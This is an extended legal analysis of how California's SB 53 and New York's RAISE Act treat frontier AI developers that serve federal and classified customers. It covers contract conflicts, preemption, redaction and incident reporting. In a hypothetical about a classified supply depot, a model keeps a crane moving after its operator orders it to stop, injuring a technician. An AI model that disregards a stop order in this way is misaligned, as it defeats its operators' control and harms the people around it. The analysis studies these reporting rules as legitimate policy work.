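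Suppose an American agency, without legal authority, has the model attack a domestic company's network unsupervised, causing more than $1 billion in damage. The exclusion does not apply, and the developer must report the cyberattack. But if the agency's officers directed each step, the attack would no longer be unsupervised and would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, although it would be just as illegal. Illegal surveillance of millions of people would also fall outside the definition unless it led to mass casualties or destroyed a billion dollars' worth of property. The word "lawful" therefore brings few federal abuses back within either act, because most would not be catastrophic risks even without the exclusion.

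The exclusion does not cover state police, even when their work is lawful. If a developer supplies a state police force with a model that can act alone on computer networks, the developer's framework must cover the risk that a police operation causes a catastrophe, though police work rarely approaches 50 casualties. The National Guard is a harder case because its units usually serve under a state governor but can come under the president's command. A unit's use of the same software could therefore change from state to federal activity, and the developer's framework would have to cover only the risks from the state activity.

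Foreign armed forces don't qualify either, because both acts plainly use "federal government" to mean the US government. This barely affects an ally's lawful air strike, which, like an American one, isn't murder. It affects cyberattacks and weapons design a great deal. A developer that supplied a model to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment for work on warheads would have to treat that work as a potential catastrophic risk in its framework. It could leave out the same work at Los Alamos, which a contractor runs for the US Department of Energy, provided that a court accepted the contractor's work as the government's own.

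## When a federal contract or federal law displaces a state duty

Section 5(d) of SB 53 depends on the contract between an agency and a developer, whereas the federal-activity exclusion depends on what the agency does with a model. Under section 5(d), the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with terms that a frontier developer has agreed with a federal body. Under section 5(e), the act also does not apply where federal law preempts it, meaning that a valid federal rule overrides the state's. The RAISE Act has neither clause, so a developer with a federal contract may owe a report in New York that it does not owe in California.

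### The wording of section 5(d)

No court has interpreted the clause, and the legislature did not define a strict conflict. In preemption cases, judges distinguish between a state rule that a company cannot obey without breaking a federal one and a state rule that merely gets in the way of a federal purpose. The word "strictly" suggests that California's legislators meant the first kind of conflict. If so, a developer that could satisfy both the state and the agency with extra effort would have to make that effort, for example by asking the agency's permission or leaving operational details out of a report. A looser reading, under which any mismatch between the act and the contract would displace the state duty, might suit a company better but fits badly with the legislature's instruction to construe the act liberally.

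The phrase "to the extent that" means that only the conflicting state duty is displaced. For example, a contract that forbids a developer to describe one agency's operations does not affect the developer's framework or its reports about other customers.

The conflict must also be with the contract's "terms". An official's request to keep something confidential is not a term, and neither is an agency policy that the contract never mentions. But federal contracts routinely incorporate regulations and security guides by reference, so a binding term may appear in a document that the contract only names.

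The contract must be "between a federal government entity and a frontier developer". Agencies often obtain frontier models through a cloud provider or a defence software company, which signs one contract with the agency and another with the developer. Neither contract meets the wording of section 5(d), because the agency's contract does not include a frontier developer, unless the intermediary has trained a frontier model itself, and the developer's contract does not include the government. A developer that sells through an intermediary would have to rely on federal law instead.

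Even in a direct sale, the company that signs may be a subsidiary of the developer. The Pentagon made its $200 million OpenAI award in June 2025 to one such subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC. A subsidiary that only sells the model may not qualify as a frontier developer, because SB 53 counts affiliates only for the revenue test. A court would probably disregard this distinction if the parent company had bound itself to the same terms. The award was also an "other transaction agreement", a flexible form exempt from most procurement rules. Procurement lawyers distinguish these agreements from ordinary contracts, but they probably count as contracts under SB 53 because both sides make binding promises.

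Section 5(d) displaces "this act", which includes the protections for employees. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to enter into a contract that stops certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If a federal agency's contract contained such a ban, the act would prohibit the term, but section 5(d) would lift that prohibition. The employee might not lose much if the contract still allowed complaints to a federal inspector general, because it would then conflict only with the right to approach the state, and the other routes would remain open. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects employees who report lawbreaking to public authorities, and section 5(d) cannot displace it because it isn't part of SB 53.

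### What California dropped from SB 1047

California's legislators took the phrase "strictly conflict" from SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024. Section 22603(j) of *SB 1047* would have lifted the developer's safety duties from "products or services" to the extent that those duties "would strictly conflict" with a federal contract. Unlike SB 53's clause, it covered only the section containing those duties, so the bill's separate whistleblower section would have applied regardless of any federal contract.

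SB 1047 also had a second paragraph, which SB 53 lacks. It kept the duties in force for every use of a model that was not the subject of a federal contract, even if a federal body had already developed, trained or used the same model.

Suppose a federal agency buys a model that is also sold to the public, and the contract forbids the developer from publishing any results of its tests for cyberattack skills. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of those results when it releases the model to the public, but the developer can argue that it need not do so because publication would strictly conflict with a term of a federal contract. SB 1047's second paragraph would have kept the public release fully subject to the bill.

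The argument has weaknesses. The developer could publish the summary with the sensitive results redacted on national-security grounds, which would satisfy the state and probably the agency. A court could also read "to the extent that" as limiting the clause to the agency's own copy of the model. The provision's omission from SB 53 is weak evidence that legislators rejected it, because SB 1047 never became law and legislators rewrote most of it for SB 53.

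### Three contract terms

Section 5(d) is most likely to matter for incident reports, because the developer's right to redact covers only the documents it publishes under the act. Suppose a developer's contract with a federal agency forbids it to disclose "any information concerning the agency's use of the model" outside the federal government. If a spy copies the model's weights from the agency's server and someone dies as a result, the developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but doing so would breach the contract.

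California requires the report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer could perhaps report that someone had stolen the model's weights and that a person had died, without mentioning the agency. If the ban on disclosure covers only the agency's use, the developer can comply with both obligations and must still report. If the ban covers the existence of any incident, the developer cannot comply with both, and section 5(d) lifts the duty to report.

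Many confidentiality clauses allow disclosures that the law requires, so they create no conflict. Others allow disclosure with the agency's written consent. Under the stricter reading, the developer must ask for that consent, and a conflict arises only if the agency refuses. If the agency hasn't answered by the fifteenth day, the developer can argue that it was still barred from disclosing, and the attorney general can ask how soon the developer requested consent.

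A ban of this kind would rarely lift the 24-hour duty to alert an appropriate authority when lives are in imminent danger. The act doesn't require the authority to be Californian, so the developer can comply with both the ban and the duty by alerting the FBI.

Section 5(d) does not require the contract to be older than the incident, so an agency might also add the ban afterward. Federal contracts commonly let the contracting officer order certain changes, and the parties can agree on others. If they amended the contract ten days after the theft, the developer would have a conflicting term before its report was due.

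A developer's framework might promise filters against weapons questions on every model above a certain danger threshold, while an agency's contract requires a copy without them. SB 53 does not itself require the filters, and the developer may rewrite its framework. The company could therefore add an exception for vetted government customers, publish the change, and then deliver the unfiltered copy without breaching either the contract or SB 53. On that view, the two obligations do not strictly conflict.

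The company could reply that a conflict must be judged by the framework in force when the agency demands delivery. This reading is reasonable, but it would let a company escape a duty it could meet with a short amendment. It would also deprive the public of notice that the company had loosened its rules, which is the only thing the act guarantees when that happens.

Even if section 5(d) excused delivering an unfiltered copy, the ban on materially misleading statements would still apply, because a contract that requires only the delivery doesn't require the developer to mislead anyone. If the contract also required secrecy about that copy, the developer could comply with both the contract and the ban by no longer promising filters on every copy.

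The Pentagon's standard wording is less specific than this example. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. OpenAI later published part of its own agreement with the department. The agreement permits use for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI said it kept control over its technical safeguards. Such a term governs what the customer may do with the model but does not clearly require the developer to remove a filter, so it probably does not strictly conflict with a framework that promises one.

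The conflict would be harder to deny if the agency showed that the filter blocked lawful work, such as research into defences against nerve agents, and that the contract entitled it to a model that would do that work. "Lawful" is also ambiguous. A developer could argue that delivering a model in breach of its framework is unlawful under SB 53, so the contract term never required that delivery. The agency would reply with the more natural reading, that "lawful" refers to the agency's own activity, for which federal law sets the limits.

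If a federal contract covers price, delivery and security but not incident reports or frameworks, section 5(d) has no effect. The developer owes the same duties as it would for a commercial customer, subject to the federal-activity exclusion. An agency's strong preference for secrecy, or an official's warning that a report would damage the relationship, does not change this. To rely on section 5(d), a developer needs to point to specific wording in the contract.

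### Whether the parties can create the conflict themselves

Section 5(d) applies regardless of why a term is in the contract, even if the developer proposed it. The agency need not show that the term serves national security or that a federal regulation requires it. The clause also does not require the developer to tell the state that it is relying on a contract, so the state's files may not show that an incident went unreported.

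Agencies and developers will often both want confidentiality, the agency to protect its operations and the developer perhaps to avoid publicity about a model's failure. Neither has much reason to protect the state's interest in the report.

A court would have some grounds for preventing abuse. A contract conflicts with a duty to disclose only if it forbids disclosure, so a term that merely permits the developer to stay silent would not be enough. A term that the agency would waive on request does not make compliance impossible either. In California, private parties generally cannot contract out of a law that exists for a public reason, and a judge might apply the same principle to a term that the developer had inserted for its own benefit. That would be difficult, because section 5(d) expressly lets contracts displace the act and contains no test of motive. The developer would ordinarily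 have to prove that an exception applies, which would at least require showing the term to the judge.

In the extreme case, a developer could promise a federal agency by contract not to publish any safety framework. On a literal reading, that promise would lift the company's duty to publish one with respect to all its customers. A court would very likely resist that reading, reasoning that a contract about one agency's work cannot strictly conflict with what the company tells everyone else. SB 1047's second paragraph would have resolved the question.

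The rest of California law still applies when SB 53 is displaced. Section 5(c) makes the act's duties additional to those in other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and breach of the Unfair Competition Law. A federal contract that lifted a duty under SB 53 would not by itself defeat such claims.

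### New York's omission

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act reproduces SB 53's section 5(c) almost word for word as section 1424, but omits California's next two clauses, on federal contracts and on preemption. Since legislators copied the neighbouring clause, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that they overlooked these two. The amendment also repealed and replaced the entire article that the legislature passed in June 2025, so a developer cannot rely on the earlier version for a missing exception.

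DIGIT, New York's regulator, probably could not issue a rule excusing federal contractors from reporting incidents, because that would remove a duty the legislature imposed. It could make reporting easier, for example by accepting a bare notice that omits the customer's name.

From 1 January 2027, a developer covered by both acts could have a federal contract that lifts its duty to report an incident to California but not its duty to report it to New York. Filing in New York might breach the contract, and not filing might bring a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. DIGIT may also share incident reports with other governmental bodies, so California could learn from New York about an incident that the contract had kept from California's emergency office. A well-advised developer would insist on a contractual exception for disclosures that state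 law requires, which would also remove the conflict in California.

Federal incident rules can replace either state's own, but only if that state agrees. California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that sets equivalent or stricter reporting standards and is intended to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard, after which breaking that standard violates the state act. New York requires developers to send it a copy of each federal report at the same time as they send the report to federal authorities. California does not require a copy, so its office might receive nothing.

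A contract cannot be designated in this way. Existing defence rules are also a poor fit. The Pentagon requires many contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but that rule is meant to protect defence information, and a contractor could comply with it without assessing a model for catastrophic risk.

### When federal law overrides the state anyway

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Section 5(e) of SB 53 only restates this rule, so New York's omission of a similar clause has no effect. New York's omission of a contract clause does matter, because a federal contract is not itself a federal law. In *Coventry Health Care v. Nevils* (2017), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the terms of federal employees' health-insurance contracts override state law, but it attributed that effect to the statute, not the contracts. For a federal contract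 term to override a state duty, a developer in New York likewise needs a statute or binding regulation that gives the term that effect.

Congress can displace state law expressly or by occupying a whole field, but it has done neither for frontier AI safety. That leaves conflict preemption, which displaces a state law if a company cannot obey both it and federal law, or if it is a serious obstacle to what Congress intended. A developer that could not describe an incident without revealing classified information would have a strong preemption claim, because federal criminal law, and not just its contract, forbids the disclosure. If the information were merely embarrassing to the agency, the developer would have little to rely on except the contract.

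Intergovernmental immunity is a separate rule that protects the federal government even where Congress has passed no relevant statute. A state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or those who deal with it.

The Supreme Court applied the ban on discrimination in *United States v. Washington* (2022). Washington State had presumed that certain illnesses among some workers at Hanford, a former nuclear-weapons site, were caused by their work, which made it easier for them to claim compensation. The law covered federal contractors' workers there, but not comparable workers for the state or private employers. Its costs therefore fell on the federal government, and the Court unanimously struck it down.

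Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act resembles that law, because a developer's duties depend on its model and its revenue, not on whether it sells to the Pentagon, and the federal-activity exclusion treats the federal government better than other customers. The ruling would matter if a state tried to close the gap that the exclusion leaves. For example, a new accident-reporting duty that applied only to military deployments would single out the government's suppliers and invite the same challenge.

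*GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) is more useful to a developer. California had banned private companies from operating detention centres, and GEO Group ran such centres for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). An enlarged panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the ban was probably unconstitutional. Although the ban regulated the contractor and not ICE itself, ICE relied on private centres, so the law would have given California a veto over how the federal government detained people.

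A developer could argue that a state exercises the same sort of veto when it penalises the developer for delivering a model that an agency ordered. This argument would have been strong against the original RAISE Act, which barred some deployments outright. The amended act has no such bar, and a company whose own framework forbids the delivery can amend the framework, so the state has not decided what the agency may buy.

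Reporting duties are even less like the law in *GEO Group*. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let a state require liquor suppliers to file monthly reports on their shipments to military bases and to label the bottles. The vote was 5–4 with no majority opinion, but the result favours a state that wants information from federal suppliers without controlling what they sell. A developer would argue that intelligence software is different from liquor because a report about it could reveal how an operation works. That objection applies more to particular details than to the duty to report.

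New York's rule against operating without a current disclosure statement may be easier to challenge. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a company building on an air force base, because the federal government had already judged the company fit for the work. DIGIT has no power like Arkansas's to judge a developer's fitness, but *Leslie Miller* would become relevant if the state tried to stop a federal supplier from operating because its disclosure statement was late.

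*GEO Group* binds federal trial courts in California, where section 5(d) already helps developers. Developers need the case more in New York, but it would be only persuasive there because New York is in a different circuit.

| Contract term | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban on disclosing incidents | Section 5(d) lifts the state reporting duty as far as the ban reaches | The duty continues unless federal law itself requires the secrecy or immunity applies |
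| Demand to remove a promised safeguard | Probably no strict conflict, since the developer can amend its framework | The developer must amend its framework or try an argument based on *GEO Group* |
| Silence | Duties continue | Duties continue |

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried for a year to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge these laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The funding restriction puts financial pressure on states but does not suspend their laws.

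Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on 9 January. Under her memo, as described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force would argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations or were otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department was to identify state laws to challenge. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts this with airline deregulation, where Congress itself barred states from regulating prices and routes. Creating the task force did not change any company's duties, and a developer that stopped complying with SB 53 because of the order would have no defence.

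The administration's main court case challenged a 2024 Colorado law that required developers and users of AI to take care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May, before any court had ruled.

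The department's argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't deal with discrimination. Two of xAI's own arguments might, including its claim that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states, because SB 53 has no express territorial limit. However, in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law merely because it had large effects on businesses elsewhere.

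xAI also objected on free-speech grounds to Colorado's disclosure duties. California and New York oblige companies to write and publish their own accounts of risk, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined hate speech and extremism. Test results and security practices are less politically contested than definitions of hate speech, so the state would have a better case for SB 53, but this looks like the most serious constitutional challenge to the framework and transparency duties. It would apply whether or not a developer had government customers.

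The Justice Department appears not to have sued over either act. On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche replaced Bondi's task force with a Super Intelligence Task Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new task force took over the old one's staff and open matters. Its remit is broader, and its stated priorities include misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It will also coordinate the department's civil suits over AI (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026), so it could still sue a state.

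On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts. The preemption theory also fits SB 53 poorly, because the law does not specify what a model's answers must contain.

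### What Congress might do

Congress could settle most of this by statute but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a June 2026 House draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The draft would probably have suspended the framework duties in California and New York, regardless of who the developer's customers were, and replaced them with federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

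Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California and New York. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The word "new" might exempt SB 53, which is already in force. The bill is more likely to displace the RAISE Act, whose duties have not yet begun and whose regulator may still add reporting requirements.

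The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would not. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. The bill will also lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so she would have to reintroduce it.

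Under a federal floor, someone would have to compare laws that are stricter in some respects and weaker in others. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, for example, it could displace California's 15-day deadline but not New York's. California's whistleblower protections might still survive, depending on whether the laws were compared clause by clause or as a whole.

Some defenders of state power would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia opposes broad preemption, but at a panel on 1 December he said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The National Governors Association took a similar position on 22 November. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National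 AI Framework*, the governors want the federal government to oversee risks of national and international scope and the states to govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal almost entirely with the kind of risk that the governors would assign to the federal government.

A federal reporting duty would also reach developers whose government contracts now excuse them from reporting to California, unless Congress exempted defence and intelligence work. Section 5(d) lets an agency bar a developer by contract from reporting to California, but an agency generally cannot use a contract to excuse a company from an act of Congress.

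## What secrecy rules leave of published documents and incident reports

Even if no contract or federal law displaces its state duties, a developer can still disclose very little about its government work. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let it redact parts of what it publishes. If the model runs on a classified network, federal law also limits what the developer may tell the state office that receives incident reports.

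### Redacting a framework or transparency report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have almost identical redaction clauses. A developer may remove what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. Legal compliance is the simplest ground for classified material, because the developer doesn't have to judge whether disclosure would do harm. The national-security ground matters more for sensitive but unclassified details, such as which refusals a developer switched off for an agency. It covers only American security, so a company that supplies the British defence ministry would have to rely on another ground or show that revealing the British work would also endanger the United States.

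The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, but only as far as the concern that prompted it permits. Normally this might mean a note that a paragraph about a federal customer was removed for national-security reasons. If the customer's existence is secret, such a note would reveal it, so readers might see no sign that anything was removed.

A developer can also avoid redaction by writing less, because transparency reports need only include "summaries" of risk assessments. If it leaves the government version of its model out of the summary, it has no redaction to explain and no unredacted text to keep. The attorney general could object that the summary was incomplete, but would first have to learn that the version existed.

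Both state laws require developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, but neither requires them to show it to anyone or provides a way to verify a redaction. The attorney general could argue in a lawsuit that a document with unnecessary cuts is not a "compliant document", and could use general investigative powers to demand the full text. That might work for a supposed trade secret. But the developer would need federal permission to hand over classified text, so the agency that wanted the passage removed could also prevent the state from checking the removal.

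Federal industrial-security rules generally let a contractor keep classified material for two years after a contract ends, unless the agency approves a longer period or demands the material sooner. Because the federal rule would prevail over state law, a developer might have to return or destroy a classified passage that state law requires it to keep for five years.

New York's regulator, DIGIT, could obtain fuller copies of developers' frameworks than the published ones. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act, in the version the New York State Senate published, lets DIGIT consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The right to redact covers documents that a developer "publishes", so DIGIT could insist that a private copy be complete, except for anything federal law forbids the company to send. But the act's public-records exemption doesn't mention frameworks, so DIGIT would have to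 rely on New York's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep the complete copy confidential. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar power.

An independent auditor could also compare the two versions and report whether the cuts were justified, without revealing what was cut. SB 53 doesn't require such an audit. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the act for providing "disclosure of intentions" where verified compliance is needed. California has since begun to introduce outside checks through two recently signed bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading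 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The governor's advisers now want independent verification to be mandatory throughout training, development and deployment.

For now, outsiders see what a company chooses to show them. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of events and that they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor of a classified deployment would need a security clearance and the consent of both the company and the agency.

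### An accident on a classified network

Suppose a federal agency uses a fine-tuned frontier model on a classified network to control loading machinery at a supply depot. An operator orders the model to stop, but it keeps a crane moving, and the crane crushes a technician's hand. The developer must report this loss of control to the state, even though the depot's work is lawful federal activity.

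The developer's engineers at the depot will probably hear of the accident first. They hold clearances, but the company's lawyers may not, and the engineers cannot share classified details with uncleared colleagues. Neither act addresses information that one part of a company may not share with another. Courts ordinarily treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, so the reporting deadline could start before the people who file reports know about the accident. A developer that does classified work therefore needs at least one cleared lawyer or compliance officer.

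That person then has to work out what they may tell the state. Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, people can have access to classified information only if a federal agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for an authorised government task. State officials can meet these conditions. A 2010 order set up a programme for clearing them, usually up to the Secret level, which would not be enough for a top-secret network.

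California's office is more likely than most to have staff with security clearances. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told legislators on 10 August that his division includes the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), which runs the portal for AI incident reports, and the State Threat Assessment Center, which shares intelligence with federal agencies (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026, hearing transcript).

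But a clearance doesn't entitle its holder to any particular secret. The federal government, not the developer or the state, decides who needs to know. The portal, which members of the public also use, is also unsuitable for classified material. An engineer who included classified details in a report there could lose his clearance and face prosecution, and a state reporting duty would be a weak defence.

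The report therefore has to be unclassified. It might read: "On 3 March a frontier model continued to operate machinery after its user ordered it to stop. One person was injured. The model was not in internal use." Those three sentences cover everything that either state requires, but they omit the agency, the site and the fault. An official could not tell from them whether copies of the model used in hospitals and banks might also ignore an order to stop, which is what a state most needs to know.

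The agency might object even to this much. Under the 2009 order, the government may classify a combination of facts that are harmless separately if together they reveal something that needs protection, and a company's name, a date and a type of accident could do that. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes or to avoid embarrassment. A cleared employee who suspected such a motive could formally challenge the classification, but agencies have 60 days to give an initial written answer, while California requires the report within 15 days and New York within 72 hours.

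Unclassified facts can also be hard to release in time. A standard Defense Department clause bars contractors from giving outsiders unclassified information about a contract without the contracting officer's written approval, which they must request at least ten business days (normally two calendar weeks) before release. A developer that asked on the day it discovered an accident could just meet California's deadline if the officer answered promptly, but it would miss New York's by well over a week.

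Neither act requires the developer to update its report if it learns more. DIGIT could change this in New York, because section 1429 also lets it require, by rule, information about what happens after a critical safety incident.

### Who can read the report

The two acts treat a report differently once a state has it.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Express limit on which staff may see it | Only if the report relates to internal use | Only if the report relates to internal use |
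| Who else may receive it | The Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities, at DIGIT's discretion |
| National-security risk in passing it on | The sender must "strongly consider" it | DIGIT "may consider" it |
| Public-records exemption | Covers reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services | Also covers copies that DIGIT passes to other public bodies |

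The limit on staff access gives more protection to a company's account of its in-house work than to an account of an accident on an army's network. Use at a customer's depot is not "internal use", so neither act restricts the crane report to staff who need it. The offices may set stricter rules for themselves.

An agency worried about secrecy might also dislike that California's reports go to Cal-CSIC. According to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, Cal-CSIC exists to bring together federal, state, local, tribal, academic and private partners and share intelligence about threats. That is useful if a model has a dangerous fault that other customers should know about. However, SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include companies or local governments. Cal-CSIC could perhaps warn a port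 operator about the fault in general terms, but the act does not authorise it to forward the report.

New York's phrase "other governmental entities" has no such limits. Read literally, it might even let DIGIT send the crane report to a foreign regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, though a court might doubt that legislators meant to allow that.

A journalist who requested an incident report from California or New York under the state's public-records law would not receive it. California's constitution requires the legislature to justify limits on public access. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the justification is that reports may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The legislators did not mention national security there, but the exemption applies to every incident report, regardless of its contents.

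The exemption protects copies held by other bodies less completely. A copy held by California's Legislature would fall under the Legislature's own open-records statute, which SB 53 does not amend, and a copy held by a federal agency would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act. That act exempts classified and confidential commercial information, but an official would have to apply those exemptions to the document. The 24-hour alert about imminent danger may go to a police force, and the ordinary rules on police records would then govern it.

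New York's exemption for summaries of internal-use risk assessments also has a drafting flaw. It covers assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. The drafters probably copied the cross-reference from California, where the duty is in the section that corresponds to New York's 1421. A court would very likely read the exemption as intended, especially since section 1422 requires DIGIT to receive the summaries confidentially. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, so the public lost its best chance of learning about government work that developers do in-house.

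### From the report to the annual count

Most of what the public can learn from incident reports will come from two annual documents, one that California's office must produce from 1 January 2027 and one that DIGIT must produce from 1 January 2028. Each goes to the state's governor and legislators. It contains "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents the office has reviewed and must omit anything that would compromise national security.

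California's document might list the crane accident as one loss-of-control incident that caused an injury. But only a few companies train frontier models, so if the accident were the only one of its kind that year, even naming its category might reveal the developer. The office might therefore merge it with other incidents or give only a total. Readers would then learn that an incident had happened, but not that a government was the customer or that a model had disobeyed an order.

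DIGIT has somewhat more freedom, because it may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could therefore tell legislators that classified deployments produce reports too thin to use, without describing any of the deployments. Neither office has to state how many details it withheld, how many published frameworks contain redactions, or how many developers relied on an exclusion to report nothing. A low incident count could therefore mean that models caused few accidents or that the law kept most of them out of the reports.

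California's attorney general must publish a similar summary of reports from employees, starting on the same date. Employees with security clearances are the most likely to know what a redaction hides, but SB 53's protections against retaliation do not authorise them to give classified information to a state official.

### What California has disclosed about 2026

California has not said how many reports it received in the law's first year. Cal OES's portal page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains who may submit what but gives no figures. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come through the portal. He gave no number, but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the reporting threshold.

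Other official sources do not provide the missing information. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date for the annual report, and in August it listed nothing as filed. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

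There may have been nothing to report, since the definitions are narrow and the incidents that became known this summer injured nobody. But the state's preparations were also incomplete. Snow testified that Cal-CSIC had briefed developers on their reporting duties after those incidents, more than six months after the duties took effect, and was still writing its operating procedures.

Snow also acknowledged that the state knew of the incidents because the companies had voluntarily disclosed them. Bauer-Kahan thought these accounts would probably help the state more than anything it would receive under SB 53. She may be right about commercial models, but not about classified deployments, because a company that discovered the crane accident could not publish an account of it without the agency's approval.

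### Reporting to federal authorities instead

Either state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. This looks like the natural solution for classified work, since a federal office could receive the full facts over a secure network.

A state can designate only a rule intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, a term that excludes risk from lawful federal activity. A Pentagon rule about harm from its own operations might therefore not qualify, while a rule about models that escape their operators' control is more likely to qualify.

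California does not require a copy of the federal report, so the crane accident could be left out of its annual document, which covers only incidents that the office "reviewed". California could avoid this by designating only rules under which the state receives some notice.

New York's requirement that DIGIT receive a copy is hard to meet if the original is classified. Federal law would forbid the developer to send a complete copy, and the act doesn't expressly allow a redacted one, because its right to redact applies only to published documents. DIGIT could reasonably accept an unclassified extract, or decline to designate a rule that relied on classified reports.

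Neither state appears to have designated any federal rule. California's portal page mentions none, and New York's act is not yet in force. There is also little to designate. Snow told legislators that the federal government had not yet provided a nationwide framework for catastrophic risk from AI. If a state designates a federal rule and the federal government later weakens it below the state's standard, the state office must withdraw the designation.

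### How the EU handles the same information

In the EU, the regulator sees more than in either state, but the public is entitled to less. The AI Office receives nearly complete versions of the documents that the Code of Practice requires. But an American company can presumably also redact what US national-security law protects, so the AI Office may not see the details of a version built for a classified US network either. The public gets only summaries, and these are published only "as necessary", in the wording that Zacherl reproduces. A summary can leave out whatever would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the company need not mark or justify each omission. The company must keep earlier versions of its model documentation until ten years after the model's release, twice as long as the states require for redacted text.

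Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The protected interests include trade secrets, investigations, public and national security, and information classified by the EU or a member state. Regulators may demand only the information that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may share it with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

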